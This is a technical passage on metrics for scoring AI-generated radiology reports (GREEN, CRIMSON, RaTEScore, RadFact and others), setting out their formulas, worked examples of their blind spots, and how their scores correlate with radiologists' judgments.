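RadCliQ combines four measures in a linear formula fitted to predict how many errors radiologists would count in a report. The measures are BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the cosine similarity between CheXbert's embeddings of the generated and reference reports. A lower value is better, though some papers reverse the sign or report the reciprocal. A combined score like this can weight its inputs sensibly, but it can't detect a mistake that affects none of them. It also doesn't show which statement in the report was wrong.

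### Support for each sentence

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadFact along with a report-writing model, also called MAIRA-2. RadFact uses the language model Llama 3 70B, prompted with ten worked examples, to judge whether the reference report entails each sentence of the candidate, meaning that the sentence must be true if the reference is. The share of entailed sentences is the "logical precision". Swapping the two reports gives the "logical recall".

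Entailment handles paraphrase and negation better than word matching, provided the judge reads correctly. It is also asymmetric, since "small left pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion" but not the reverse. A cautious, vague report can therefore have high precision, and its vagueness lowers only its recall.

On MIMIC-CXR, RadFact classified 52.9% of the sentences that MAIRA-2 wrote as supported by the reference. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact treats serious and trivial errors alike and gives no credit for a partly correct sentence, such as one that correctly reports a pneumothorax but misses that it has improved. They also note that the metric cannot detect contradictions within a report, because it evaluates one sentence at a time.

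### Errors counted by a language model

GREEN takes account of how serious an error is. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and list the errors in each. They then trained a smaller open model, with about 7 billion parameters, to do the same. It sorts errors into six categories:

- a finding in the candidate that the reference does not support
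- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference
- an omitted change since an earlier scan

The model also labels each error as clinically significant or insignificant and counts the findings on which the reports agree. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0. Insignificant errors do not affect it.

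In one of the GPT-4 outputs used to train the model, the candidate report had moved a lung infiltrate (a hazy patch) from the "upper middle" to the "upper dorsal" right field. GPT-4 listed this as one significant error and counted three matched findings, giving a score of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Two of the matches were normal findings, "Costophrenic sinuses are clear", which refers to the lower edges of the lungs, and "No other notable findings". Normal statements therefore raise the score as much as abnormal ones do. The instructions to GPT-4 also include the line "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", which is puzzling because two of the six categories concern findings that appear in only one report.

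### Severity weights in CRIMSON

Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, argue that dividing errors into significant and insignificant is too coarse. Their metric, released in March 2026, uses GPT-5.2 to extract the abnormal findings from both reports and give each a weight, following a guide written with heart and chest radiologists:

| Class of finding | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
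| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, consolidation, moderate pleural effusion |
| Not actionable, not urgent | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Degenerative changes in the spine |

The weight can depend on the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the aorta is expected at age 75 but may require action at 25. CRIMSON excludes normal findings because radiologists vary in how many they write down.

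A finding that appears in only one report counts as either false or missing. For a finding in both, GPT-5.2 checks eight attributes: location, severity, shape and appearance, measurements, certainty, underinterpretation, overinterpretation and change over time. An attribute error carries a penalty of 0.5 if it could alter treatment and no penalty otherwise. Naming the wrong lung incurs the penalty, but confusing two positions within the same lobe does not. A measurement error counts if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger nodules.

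If a matched finding has weight w and its attribute errors add up to E, it earns

credit = w × w / (w + E)

Let C be the total credit, F the summed weights of the false findings and R the summed weights of all abnormal findings in the reference. Then

S = (C − F) / R

If S is zero or positive, it is the final score. If S is negative, the final score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C. This score approaches −1 but never reaches it, however many false findings the candidate contains. If R is 0, a candidate with no weighted false findings scores 1, and any other candidate gets a negative score from the same formula.

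A report scores zero if it describes everything as normal when the patient has an abnormality with nonzero weight. Baharoon and colleagues chose this point because radiologists often start from a normal template and edit it. They interpret a negative score as meaning that a radiologist would probably need more effort to correct the report than to correct the template. But a report can also score zero if it correctly describes the patient's only abnormality, a consolidation, and invents a nodule, because the two cancel out (0.5 − 0.5 = 0). It then scores the same as a template that mentions neither, although the two reports would have very different consequences for the patient.

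Oddly, the credit formula also deducts a smaller share of the credit for a significant attribute error when the finding is more urgent: one third for an urgent finding, half for an actionable one and two thirds for a non-actionable one. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit on the grounds that an imprecise report still directs the radiologist to the abnormality. That is reasonable when a radiologist checks every draft, but less so when a clinician acts on the text directly, because a report that places a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side still earns two thirds of the credit for that finding.

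GPT-5.2 can return different outputs for the same pair of reports, so the team averaged five runs in one of their tests. They wrote the rules for chest X-rays, and other kinds of scan would need new ones.

### RadSEM, ReportQA and HARE

The RadSEM metric, from June 2026, uses a language model for only two tasks and calculates the score with ordinary code. The model first rewrites each report as short sentences with one body site and one finding each, then pairs clinically compatible sentences. A pair gets no credit if both sentences cannot be true of the same patient at the same time, whereas RaTEScore gives a reversed finding about a third of its credit. Matches at different levels of detail, such as a nodule in the left upper lobe and a nodule in the left lung, get partial credit. When a case has both abnormal and normal statements, the abnormal ones carry 90% of the weight.

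*RadSEM* leaves the impression out of its metric because a diagnosis may depend on the patient's history and the referring doctor's question, which a model that sees only the image cannot know.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReportQA*, start from the fact that clinicians use reports to answer questions. Their system, also from June 2026, turns each reference into almost 100 multiple-choice questions about 15 attributes, including presence, location, severity and certainty. A language model then tries to answer them from the candidate alone. If it gets the presence of a finding wrong, every other question about that finding also counts as wrong. Further questions ask about findings that the reference does not contain, to detect inventions. The final QAScore is the harmonic mean of two parts:

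positive part = share of questions about real findings answered correctly

negative part = exp(−λ × share of absent findings wrongly reported as present)

The constant λ sets how heavily inventions count.

*HARE* adapts RaTEScore's method to histopathology but drops the type penalty and the table of weights. It adds a separate F1 score for relations, such as the link between a diagnosis and the phrase "raises the possibility of". HARE adds the two F1 scores together without averaging them, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

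Newer metrics increasingly record the details that change a finding's meaning. *RadMatch* (September 2026) describes one that stores each finding's status, certainty and level of significance.

### One reference, two candidates

An invented case shows how far the scores can diverge. The reference lists a tension pneumothorax on the right, consolidation in the left lower lobe, a normal heart size, and no pleural effusion or rib fracture. Candidate A is correct except that it puts the pneumothorax on the left and adds free air under the diaphragm, which is often a sign of a perforated bowel.

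If CheXbert labels both texts correctly, it marks pneumothorax and consolidation as positive in both. None of its 14 labels covers free air in the abdomen or records the side of a finding. Precision and recall are therefore both 1, and candidate A gets a perfect label F1.

For GREEN, four findings match: the consolidation, the heart size, the absence of effusion, and the absence of fracture. The wrong side and the invented free air are two significant errors, so the score is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67.

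For CRIMSON, the pneumothorax has a weight of 1 and one attribute error of 0.5, so it gets 1 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The consolidation gets its full 0.5. The free air is an urgent false finding, which subtracts 1. The reference weights add up to 1.5, so the score is (0.67 + 0.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 0.11.

Candidate B denies the pneumothorax and gets everything else right:

| Metric | Candidate A: wrong side, invented free air | Candidate B: pneumothorax denied |
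|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Label F1 scores A higher, and the other two metrics score B higher. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about which is worse, since A might lead someone to put a needle into the healthy side of the chest and B might leave a dying patient untreated. B still gets 0.80 on GREEN, mainly because it correctly reports three normal findings.

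### Why factuality is not accuracy

Label F1 is the closest of these measures to accuracy because it scores only the diagnostic labels. Plain label accuracy is even more lenient. Candidate B gets 13 of the 14 labels right, an accuracy of 0.93, because most labels are negative for most patients and therefore easy to match.

A report can have accurate labels and still be factually poor, as candidate A shows. A label does not record where a finding is or how severe it is, so a trace of pleural fluid and a chest half full of it get the same label. Claims outside the list of labels are not scored. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) adds that CheXbert counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each.

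The reverse failure, a high score for a wrong diagnosis, matters more for diagnosis. In the earlier case of the 70-year-old with a fever and a cough, the reference report has four findings and the impression "pneumonia". A candidate that copies all four findings correctly but concludes "heart failure" has a diagnostic accuracy of 0. If each item is a separate sentence, RadFact counts four of the five as supported in each direction, so precision and recall are both 0.8. GREEN gives 0.8 if its model counts the wrong diagnosis as one error, and 0.67 if it counts two, a false diagnosis and a missing one. RadSEM removes the impression before scoring, so it gives the report full marks.

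This happens because most factuality metrics add up or average many statements, and the diagnosis is only one of them. If both reports had listed ten more normal findings, GREEN would have risen from 0.8 to 14/15, or 0.93, with the diagnosis still wrong.

CRIMSON excludes normal findings, which prevents this kind of inflation but not every kind. Suppose a patient has four actionable findings, each with a weight of 0.5, and one is a nodule that turns out to be an early lung cancer. A candidate report that describes the other three perfectly but misses the nodule scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. The weights reflect how urgent a type of finding usually is, so the finding that decides a particular patient's diagnosis may have only a moderate weight.

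In practice, researchers often leave the diagnosis out of the comparison. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Reporting Practice Matters* that in September 2026 the ReXrank leaderboard listed 29 models for writing the findings section but only nine for writing the findings and impression together. A high score on findings is evidence that a model describes images as radiologists do, but only weak evidence that it would name the right disease.

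### The reference as a stand-in for the patient

A reference-based score is informative about the patient only as far as the reference is correct and complete. Kontogeorgis and colleagues had radiologists judge reports against the images. The radiologists found 30 of the 97 original reference reports clinically inadmissible, meaning wrong about something they considered relevant. The 97 cases came from one public dataset and were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample, so the rate may differ elsewhere. But if the rate is close to 31%, a model that read every image perfectly would lose marks in many cases for disagreeing with a faulty report.

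The same report can score differently against two correct references. Jeong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite references in other reporting styles, for example by condensing the normal findings or replacing "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged cardiac silhouette". Board-certified radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% had the same implications for the patient's care. Jeong and colleagues then scored the reports of nine models against both versions. On MIMIC-CXR, with RadCliQ as the metric, condensing the normal findings moved CheXOne from third place to first and Libra from first to second. The models' reports had not changed, so the original ranking partly reflected which model wrote most like the radiologists at that hospital.

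References also contain information that the image does not. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one and write that an effusion is "unchanged" or "improved". When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier scans, it still made such comparisons about as often as the reports in the dataset, at a rate close to 75%, although it had no earlier scans to compare. If the model writes "unchanged" and the reference happens to agree, a reference-based metric scores the guess as correct.

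An error shared by both reports does not lower the score, as when the radiologist and the model both overlook a nodule. *RadRef* (2026) criticises reference-based metrics because they cannot use image evidence that is missing from both reports, and proposes a metric that compares the model's report directly with the image. This metric does not depend on one radiologist's wording, but it relies on another model's interpretation of the image, which can also be wrong.

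Having radiologists reread the image gives better evidence, but it may not settle the diagnosis either. Doctors may not know whether a consolidation was pneumonia or a tumour until they biopsy it or see whether it clears after antibiotics.

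## What the formulas imply about coherence

The definition of RaTEScore determines which changes to a text can alter its score, so part of the question about coherence can be answered without an experiment. Once the tagger has run, the calculation uses only two lists of entities, one per report, and Zhao and colleagues define an entity as just a name and a type. Each directional score is a weighted average over one of the lists, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. A change to a text that keeps the same entities, in any order, therefore leaves the score unchanged whatever the reference, except possibly when there are ties in the matching.

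### A scrambled argument

The following four-sentence argument for pneumonia is invented. It mentions pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), a common effect of heart failure.

> The right lower lobe shows consolidation. There is no pulmonary oedema. Because of this, there is no sign of heart failure. The diagnosis is therefore pneumonia.

If the tagger makes no mistakes, it extracts five entities: right lower lobe (Anatomy), consolidation (Abnormality), pulmonary oedema (Non-Abnormality), heart failure (Non-Disease) and pneumonia (Disease). Now exchange the second and third sentences:

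> The right lower lobe shows consolidation. Because of this, there is no sign of heart failure. There is no pulmonary oedema. The diagnosis is therefore pneumonia.

The text is still fluent, but both inferences are now bad. Consolidation in one lobe does not rule out heart failure, and a lack of oedema is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. The tagger works one sentence at a time, and no sentence has changed, so it returns the same five entities. If the first text is the reference, the scrambled one gets a perfect score of 1, as do all 24 possible orders of the four sentences.

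Changing a connecting word has the same effect in most cases. If "Because of this" becomes "Despite this" in the original, the text implies that a lack of oedema would normally point to heart failure. Neither phrase is an entity. However, the tagger reads the whole sentence, so the new wording might change the label of "heart failure" and therefore the score. Such a change would be a tagging error and could raise the score as easily as lower it.

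The penalty, the table of weights and the encoder all operate on the entity lists, so no change to them can distinguish two texts with identical lists. Improving the tagger would not help either, because a perfect tagger would remove even the differences that tagging errors create between lists.

Other metrics ignore order too. *RadSEM* keeps a report's statements in their original order to make them easier to inspect, but notes that its scoring formula does not use the order directly. The word "despite" does change a BLEU score, because BLEU counts words, but replacing "shows" with a harmless synonym changes the score in the same way.

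### A report that contradicts itself

Suppose the reference contains only "No pleural effusion", and a candidate contains both that statement and "Pleural effusion is present". All weights are equal, and the type-mismatch penalty p is 0.36, as in the Foley catheter calculation.

The candidate's first entity matches the reference entity's name and type, so it scores 1. The second matches only the name, so it scores 0.36. Their average, 0.68, serves as precision. For recall, the reference's single entity could be matched with either candidate entity, since all the names are identical and both pairs have a cosine similarity of 1. Recall is 1 if the software picks the entity of the same type and 0.36 if it picks the other.

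| Candidate | Precision | Recall | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both statements, tie goes to the correct one | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Both statements, tie goes to the false one | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| "Pleural effusion is present" | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

If the software breaks ties by position in the list, reversing the two sentences could change the score from 0.81 to 0.47, or vice versa. Sentence order can affect the score only through this tie-breaking, which is unrelated to the logic of the text.

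The contradictory candidate scores higher than the plainly wrong one however the tie is broken. Half of what it states is correct, which could justify the higher score, but a clinician who has only the candidate cannot tell which half.

In a longer report, a contradiction barely lowers the score. If a reference has ten equally weighted entities, including the absent effusion, a candidate that copies all ten and then adds "Pleural effusion is present" scores 0.97 or 0.94, depending on how the tie is resolved. A candidate that instead adds an unrelated abnormality, with a similarity of 0.36 to its nearest match, also scores 0.97, so the metric can give the same score to a report that contradicts itself and one that mentions an extra finding.

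It might seem easy to add a check for any term that appears as both present and absent. The entity list does not contain enough information for that. Compare two texts:

- There is a pleural effusion in the right chest. There is no pleural effusion in the left chest.
- There is a pleural effusion in the right chest and in the left chest. There is no pleural effusion.

The first is an ordinary report and the second is nonsense, but both yield the same list of entities: "pleural effusion" once as Abnormality and once as Non-Abnormality, "right chest", and "left chest". A check that uses only this list would have to pass both or reject both.

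Newer metrics penalise the false statement more heavily but still treat it as a disagreement with the reference. RadSEM's ban on pairing incompatible statements applies only between the candidate and reference reports, never within one report. The contradictory candidate scores 0.1 under RadSEM's formula because its correct normal statement receives the 10% of the weight reserved for normal findings, while the plainly wrong candidate scores 0. RadSEM counts the false effusion as an unmatched abnormal statement, as it would any invented abnormality.

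*RadMatch* comes closer because its rules cover a candidate that states a reference finding correctly in one place and contradicts it in another. They count the contradicting finding as one error. But a candidate that only reports the effusion also has one error, so the count does not distinguish a false report from an inconsistent one. If the reference never mentions effusions, the rules treat them as absent. The false statement again counts as one error, and the denial adds no error.

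### A sound argument by another route

A metric that rewards agreement with one argument must also penalise other good ones. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from consolidation and air bronchograms, and the reference contains only those three entities. A model given the same X-rays reports two findings that the radiologist could have mentioned but did not. The outline of the right diaphragm has disappeared, and the lower spine looks too white on the side view. Both are recognised signs of something dense in the lower lobe, and together with the patient's fever they make pneumonia a reasonable diagnosis.

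"Pneumonia" scores 1. If the other two entities have the right type but a similarity of 0.4 (an invented figure) with their nearest matches, the score is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6 in both directions. A text that copies the reference's three entities scores 1 even if it links them with "despite".

RadMatch could count four errors here, two for the missing signs and two for the unsupported ones. Its developers acknowledge that an unsupported claim may be a true finding that the radiologist omitted.

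Ruling out other diseases can also lower the score. Suppose a second model reports the consolidation, the air bronchograms and the pneumonia, and adds that there is no evidence of heart failure or of a tumour. If the nearest match for each addition is an asserted entity with a similarity of 0.4, each addition scores 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144. Precision falls to (3 + 0.288)/5 ≈ 0.66, recall stays at 1, and the final score is 0.79, about a fifth lower than it would be without the additions. RadMatch handles this case better because it does not penalise a denial that the reference does not mention.

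Researchers could reduce the problem by collecting several reference arguments per case and keeping the highest score. But they would need a reference for each acceptable line of reasoning, and a hard case may have many.

### Which limits the other metrics share

Coherence depends only on the candidate's text and medical knowledge, but a reference-based score depends on what a particular radiologist wrote, as Jeong and colleagues' experiment with rewritten references showed. So no such score can strictly measure coherence, though it might still correlate with it. How strongly it could correlate depends partly on whether the metric records any inferences.

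Among the metrics that extract entities, RadGraph F1 comes closest to measuring logical coherence, because its "Suggestive Of" relation records an inference. If the reference links consolidation to pneumonia but a candidate links the absence of oedema to pneumonia, the relation part of RadGraph F1 should fall, provided the extractor identifies both links correctly, whereas RaTEScore would not change.

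The relation still doesn't show whether a conclusion follows. The metric only checks whether the same link occurs in the reference, so "normal heart size suggests pneumonia" and "a hidden diaphragm suggests pneumonia" lose the same credit if the reference contains neither. Links of this type are also rare, so they have little influence on the average. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) describes RadGraph as covering "spatial or logical relationships", but it covers logical relationships only by matching links against the reference. The paper also describes a looser variant, RadGraph-ER, which credits an entity if its text and type are right and it takes part in at least one valid relation, without scoring what the entity is linked to.

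RadSEM gives inference an even smaller role, treating a phrase such as "suggesting infection" as a detail of the finding, like a measurement or a description of shape. A candidate that omits some details of a matched abnormality keeps 75% of the credit for that pair, and one that omits all of them keeps half.

Classifiers such as CheXbert discard contradictions before any comparison. They give each label a single status, so a text that both asserts and denies an effusion must be marked as positive, negative or uncertain. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a version of the classifier retrained to extract labels from reasoning traces, along with a score for which image regions the model inspected. These measures help show whether a trace reaches the right labels and focuses on the right regions, but neither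 tests whether one step supports the next.

Language models that count errors differ because they read both texts in full and could notice a contradiction. But GREEN's instructions list six error categories, all of which describe a difference from the reference. The model writes a free-text explanation before it lists the errors, and it might remark there that the candidate contradicts itself. However, Ostmeier and colleagues compute the score with a pattern search that extracts the error counts, so the remark would matter only if the model also counted the problem in one of the six categories. In the effusion example, it would probably count one match and one false finding, for a score of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In April 2026, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* still included GREEN's instructions among its prompts.

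*Beyond Scalar Scores* (June 2026) is an exception because its prompt defines internal inconsistencies and logical contradictions as "critical" errors, such as describing a structure that the report has already called absent. This suggests that counting only differences from the reference is a design choice, which a few extra lines of instruction can change. However, the prompt does not make clear how to record critical errors. It requires every error to fit one of 12 categories, and its rule for error-free reports mentions only the fields for significant and insignificant errors. The definition also covers contradictions but not unsupported conclusions, so it would not include inferring pneumonia from a normal heart.

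### What a near-perfect match guarantees

These metrics can provide indirect evidence of coherence. Radiologists' reports are usually coherent, so a candidate report that matches one almost perfectly will usually be coherent too. A hospital that only wants to know whether a model writes reports like its radiologists' may not need a separate test of coherence.

A candidate with a logical precision of 1 on RadFact cannot contradict itself, provided the reference is consistent and the judge has made no mistakes. A score of 1 means that the reference entails every sentence in the candidate. If the candidate contained both a statement and its denial, the reference would entail both and so contradict itself. The result holds even though RadFact never compares two of the candidate's sentences with each other.

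A RaTEScore of exactly 1 offers nearly the same protection, since every entity must then match one with the same type and an equivalent name. A score just below 1 offers incomplete protection, since the ten-entity candidate that both denied and asserted an effusion scored up to 0.97.

A score of 1 does not establish support, because the scrambled argument also scores 1. This matters less for reports, which rarely spell out their inferences, so a list of correct findings with the correct impression leaves little to scramble. It matters more for reasoning traces, which are meant to show the inferences. It is plausible that a language model that gets every finding right is unlikely to connect them with nonsense, but that is a claim about how models behave, and the formula does not guarantee it.

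The guarantee against contradictions weakens quickly as the reference supports fewer statements, because the guarantee covers a pair of statements only if the reference supports both. Ten statements form 45 pairs. If the reference supports all ten, no pair can conflict. If it supports nine, 36 pairs are safe. If it supports six, only 15 are, so a precision of 0.6 rules out contradictions in just a third of the pairs. The other 30 may be consistent, but the score provides no evidence about them.

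Missing statements similarly weaken support for a conclusion. If a conclusion rests on three findings and a model reports each one half the time, independently of the others, only one report in eight will include all three. The rest will omit at least one finding that supports the conclusion.

Coherent and incoherent texts can get the same middling score. For the earlier reference with consolidation, air bronchograms and pneumonia, a candidate might read "There is no consolidation. Air bronchograms are present. The diagnosis is pneumonia." This is incoherent because it denies the solid lung that makes the air bronchograms visible. One of its three entities has the wrong type, so it scores (0.36 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.79, the same as the careful argument that ruled out heart failure and a tumour.

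| Candidate | Coherent | RaTEScore |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia "despite" the consolidation and air bronchograms | No | 1.00 |
| The reference's argument, with two other diseases ruled out | Yes | 0.79 |
| Consolidation denied, the rest copied | No | 0.79 |
| Pneumonia inferred from two other signs | Yes | 0.60 |

Current models are mostly in this middle range. RadMatch's developers tested ten chest X-ray models, and the best recovered 49% of the clinically significant findings in MIMIC-CXR references and 60% in IU-Xray, an easier collection. The 13 CT models recovered at most 38% on any dataset, and on abdominal and chest scans they added 0.4 to 3.2 unsupported significant claims per report.

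Merlin, one of the CT models, generated reports saying the uterus had been removed for 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. If such a generated report also mentioned the prostate, a reference-based metric would count one match and one unsupported claim, although hardly any patient could fit both statements.

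## How well the metrics agree with radiologists

Several teams have tested how closely the metrics' scores follow radiologists' opinions of real reports. Across their studies, Kendall's correlation ranges from 0.27 to 0.57 for RaTEScore and from slightly below zero to 0.50 for CheXbert. Much of this variation comes from how each team chose its reports and questioned its raters.

### ReXVal

ReXVal is the most widely used set of ratings. In *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR and paired each reference report with four candidates. Each candidate is a radiologist's report on a different patient, chosen from MIMIC-CXR as the best match to the reference according to one of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1.

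Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in each of the 200 pairs without knowing where the candidates came from. They sorted the errors into the six categories that GREEN later adopted and counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately.

Zhao and colleagues compared RaTEScore with the average number of errors radiologists counted per report and found a Kendall correlation of 0.527. They took the figures for the other metrics from an earlier paper: 0.515 for RadGraph F1, 0.511 for BERTScore, 0.499 for CheXbert similarity and 0.462 for BLEU. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.527 means that RaTEScore and the radiologists ranked 76.4% of all pairs of reports in the same order, compared with 75.8% for RadGraph F1. With only 200 reports, this difference could easily be due to chance.

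Zhao and colleagues criticise ReXVal because longer reports have more room for error. Reports of fewer than 10 words commonly had no errors, while those of more than 25 words had over three on average. Someone who ranked the reports by word count alone would therefore agree with the radiologists fairly often. A metric whose scores happen to fall as reports get longer would likewise gain some correlation from length alone.

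Zhao and colleagues give the example of two pairs of reports that both averaged 1.33 errors. One pair is short and describes a breathing tube. The other is much longer, and they count more than ten differences in it. The example also shows why counting differences is a poor guide. In the tube pair, the reference put the tip of the tube within 1 cm of the point where the windpipe divides, which is too low, and the radiologist had discussed it with another doctor. The candidate put it about 3.5 cm from that point, which is acceptable. Dividing errors by length, as Zhao and colleagues prefer, would rightly give the tube report a worse score, but only because it is short.

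Baharoon and colleagues later reanalysed ReXVal to test CRIMSON, their severity-weighted metric. They compared each metric with the number of clinically significant errors only, and treated the four sets of 50 candidates separately:

| Metric | Chosen by CheXbert | Chosen by BERTScore | Chosen by RadGraph F1 | Chosen by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
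| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

RadGraph F1 agrees with radiologists better than RaTEScore does in all four sets, and so does ROUGE-L, which only compares words, in three. The small lead that Zhao and colleagues reported for RaTEScore was absent when different software was used and different errors were counted. But these figures are imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval for RaTEScore's 0.39 runs from 0.17 to 0.57.

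CRIMSON and GREEN each lead in two sets, so the test does not clearly favour the newer metric. The best predictor overall, at 0.77 to 0.80, was a severity-weighted error count that the team derived from CRIMSON's output. This is some evidence that the severity weights reflect what radiologists consider a significant error.

### RaTE-Eval

Zhao and colleagues built RaTE-Eval to correct for report length and go beyond chest X-rays. Its reports come from MIMIC-IV and cover nine imaging methods and 22 body regions. As in ReXVal, the candidates are existing text written by radiologists. They used five metrics, including RaTEScore itself, to find the closest match for each reference.

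In the first part, two radiologists with more than five years of practice compared 2,215 pairs of single sentences. They counted the actual and possible errors in each pair, and the rating is the first count divided by the second. One error therefore gives a rating of 1 in a sentence with one finding and 0.25 in a sentence with four. RaTEScore's Pearson correlation with these ratings was 0.54, the highest of the metrics tested.

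For 1,856 longer passages, counting every error was impractical, so the radiologists gave a score from 0 to 5. The scale mostly reflects the share of diagnoses that are right: about 75% for a 4, 50% for a 3 and 25% for a 2. RaTEScore again came first:

| Metric | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.462 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.624 | 0.582 | 0.439 |
| SPICE | 0.623 | 0.605 | 0.453 |
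| BERTScore | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.413 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.496 | 0.403 | 0.294 |
| BLEU | 0.409 | 0.404 | 0.289 |

SPICE was designed for image captions and uses no medical knowledge, yet it comes within 0.01 of RaTEScore on both rank correlations. The test set contains only about a fifth of the passages, so a gap that small is weak evidence of a real difference.

RaTEScore also had an advantage because its developers built the benchmark and fitted the metric's penalty and weights to the other four fifths of the ratings. Testing on separate pairs guards against memorising individual answers, but the test pairs still share the training pairs' hospital data, selection method and rating scale.

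*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* gives an idea of how much training on one dataset can raise a judge's results on that dataset. It trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, on the RaTE-Eval training passages. The trained model reached a Kendall correlation of 0.578 on the RaTE-Eval test passages, compared with 0.463 for the best untrained judge, but only 0.185 on a different set of chest X-ray ratings. RaTEScore has much less scope to adapt to one set of ratings, because its scoring step has only 26 fitted numbers, but its results on other teams' data are still the better guide to how well it agrees with radiologists.

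### Ratings of reports written by models

ReXVal and RaTE-Eval test metrics on human writing, although the metrics are mainly used to score models. Yu and colleagues also selected candidates by a method that favoured those close to the reference, and they warn that the ratings may not represent generated reports that differ a lot from it.

RadPref, another set of ratings from Baharoon and colleagues, has 100 reference reports with two candidate reports each. MedGemma, a medical model that reads images, generated some of the candidates. The others were existing reports or reports that a language model had edited. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated each candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). The team then checked whether the difference between the two candidates' ratings matched the difference between their metric scores.

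CRIMSON agreed best with the radiologists, nearly as well as they agreed with one another. But cardiothoracic radiologists had helped write CRIMSON's severity guide, so the metric and the ratings may reflect similar judgments. Some of the candidate reports were also picked at random, and these should be easy to tell from good matches.

The RadEval expert set, from September 2025, is a harder test. *RadEval* describes 208 studies from three chest X-ray collections, each with three candidate reports written by CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and the CheXpert-Plus model. Board-certified radiologists counted errors in seven categories, ReXVal's six plus "inarticulate report/grammar". Metric scores should correlate negatively with these error counts, because a better report has a higher score and fewer errors.

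GREEN agreed most closely with the radiologists, but its Kendall correlation with the number of significant errors was only −0.183, followed by RadCliQ at −0.107. RadGraph F1, at −0.011, was no better than chance. CheXbert F1 had a correlation of +0.074, so reports with more errors tended to score slightly higher. The published comparison does not include RaTEScore.

Among candidate reports for the same study, CheXbert's correlation with the number of omitted findings was −0.503, twice as strong as GREEN's −0.250. A label-based metric can detect a missing finding that is on its list of labels, but its score does not reflect most of the other errors radiologists counted.

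Shi and colleagues included RaTEScore when they tested QAScore, their question-answering metric, on 100 pairs of reports from RadEvalX. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built that dataset in *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* by pairing reference reports from the IU-Xray collection with reports by one model, M2Tr. Two radiologists compared the texts without seeing the images and agreed on a count of errors in eight categories.

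The Kendall correlations with total errors, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, were 0.391 for QAScore, 0.315 for GREEN, 0.290 for CheXbert, 0.265 for RaTEScore and 0.124 for RadGraph F1. QAScore's own developers ran the test in which it ranked first. The order of the next three is uncertain because the test had only 100 pairs, but all of them agree with radiologists much less than the ReXVal results suggest.

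### CLARITY, a comparison with the images

In all the studies so far, the radiologists judged a candidate by comparing it with the reference report. If the reference was wrong, a candidate that repeated the mistake got a good rating from the radiologists and a good score from the metric, which counted as agreement. Kontogeorgis and colleagues avoided this problem by asking radiologists to judge the reports against the X-rays.

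MedGemma wrote ten reports per patient from the X-rays and the reason for the scan. Two board-certified radiologists then assessed all ten reports for 97 patients, along with the 97 original reports. The rating scheme, CLARITY, divides a report into 12 categories, such as pneumothorax, pleural effusion, heart silhouette and foreign material. For each category, the radiologists marked whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report was correct, incorrect or missing something. A report is admissible if it gets every relevant category right.

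By this standard, 39.4% of the generated reports were admissible, against 69% of the originals, since the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged each metric over a patient's ten reports and compared the averages with the share of those reports that were admissible. These are the Spearman correlations for seven of the 14 metric variants they tested, with RadCliQ's sign reversed so that higher is better:

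| Metric | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ (version 1) | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
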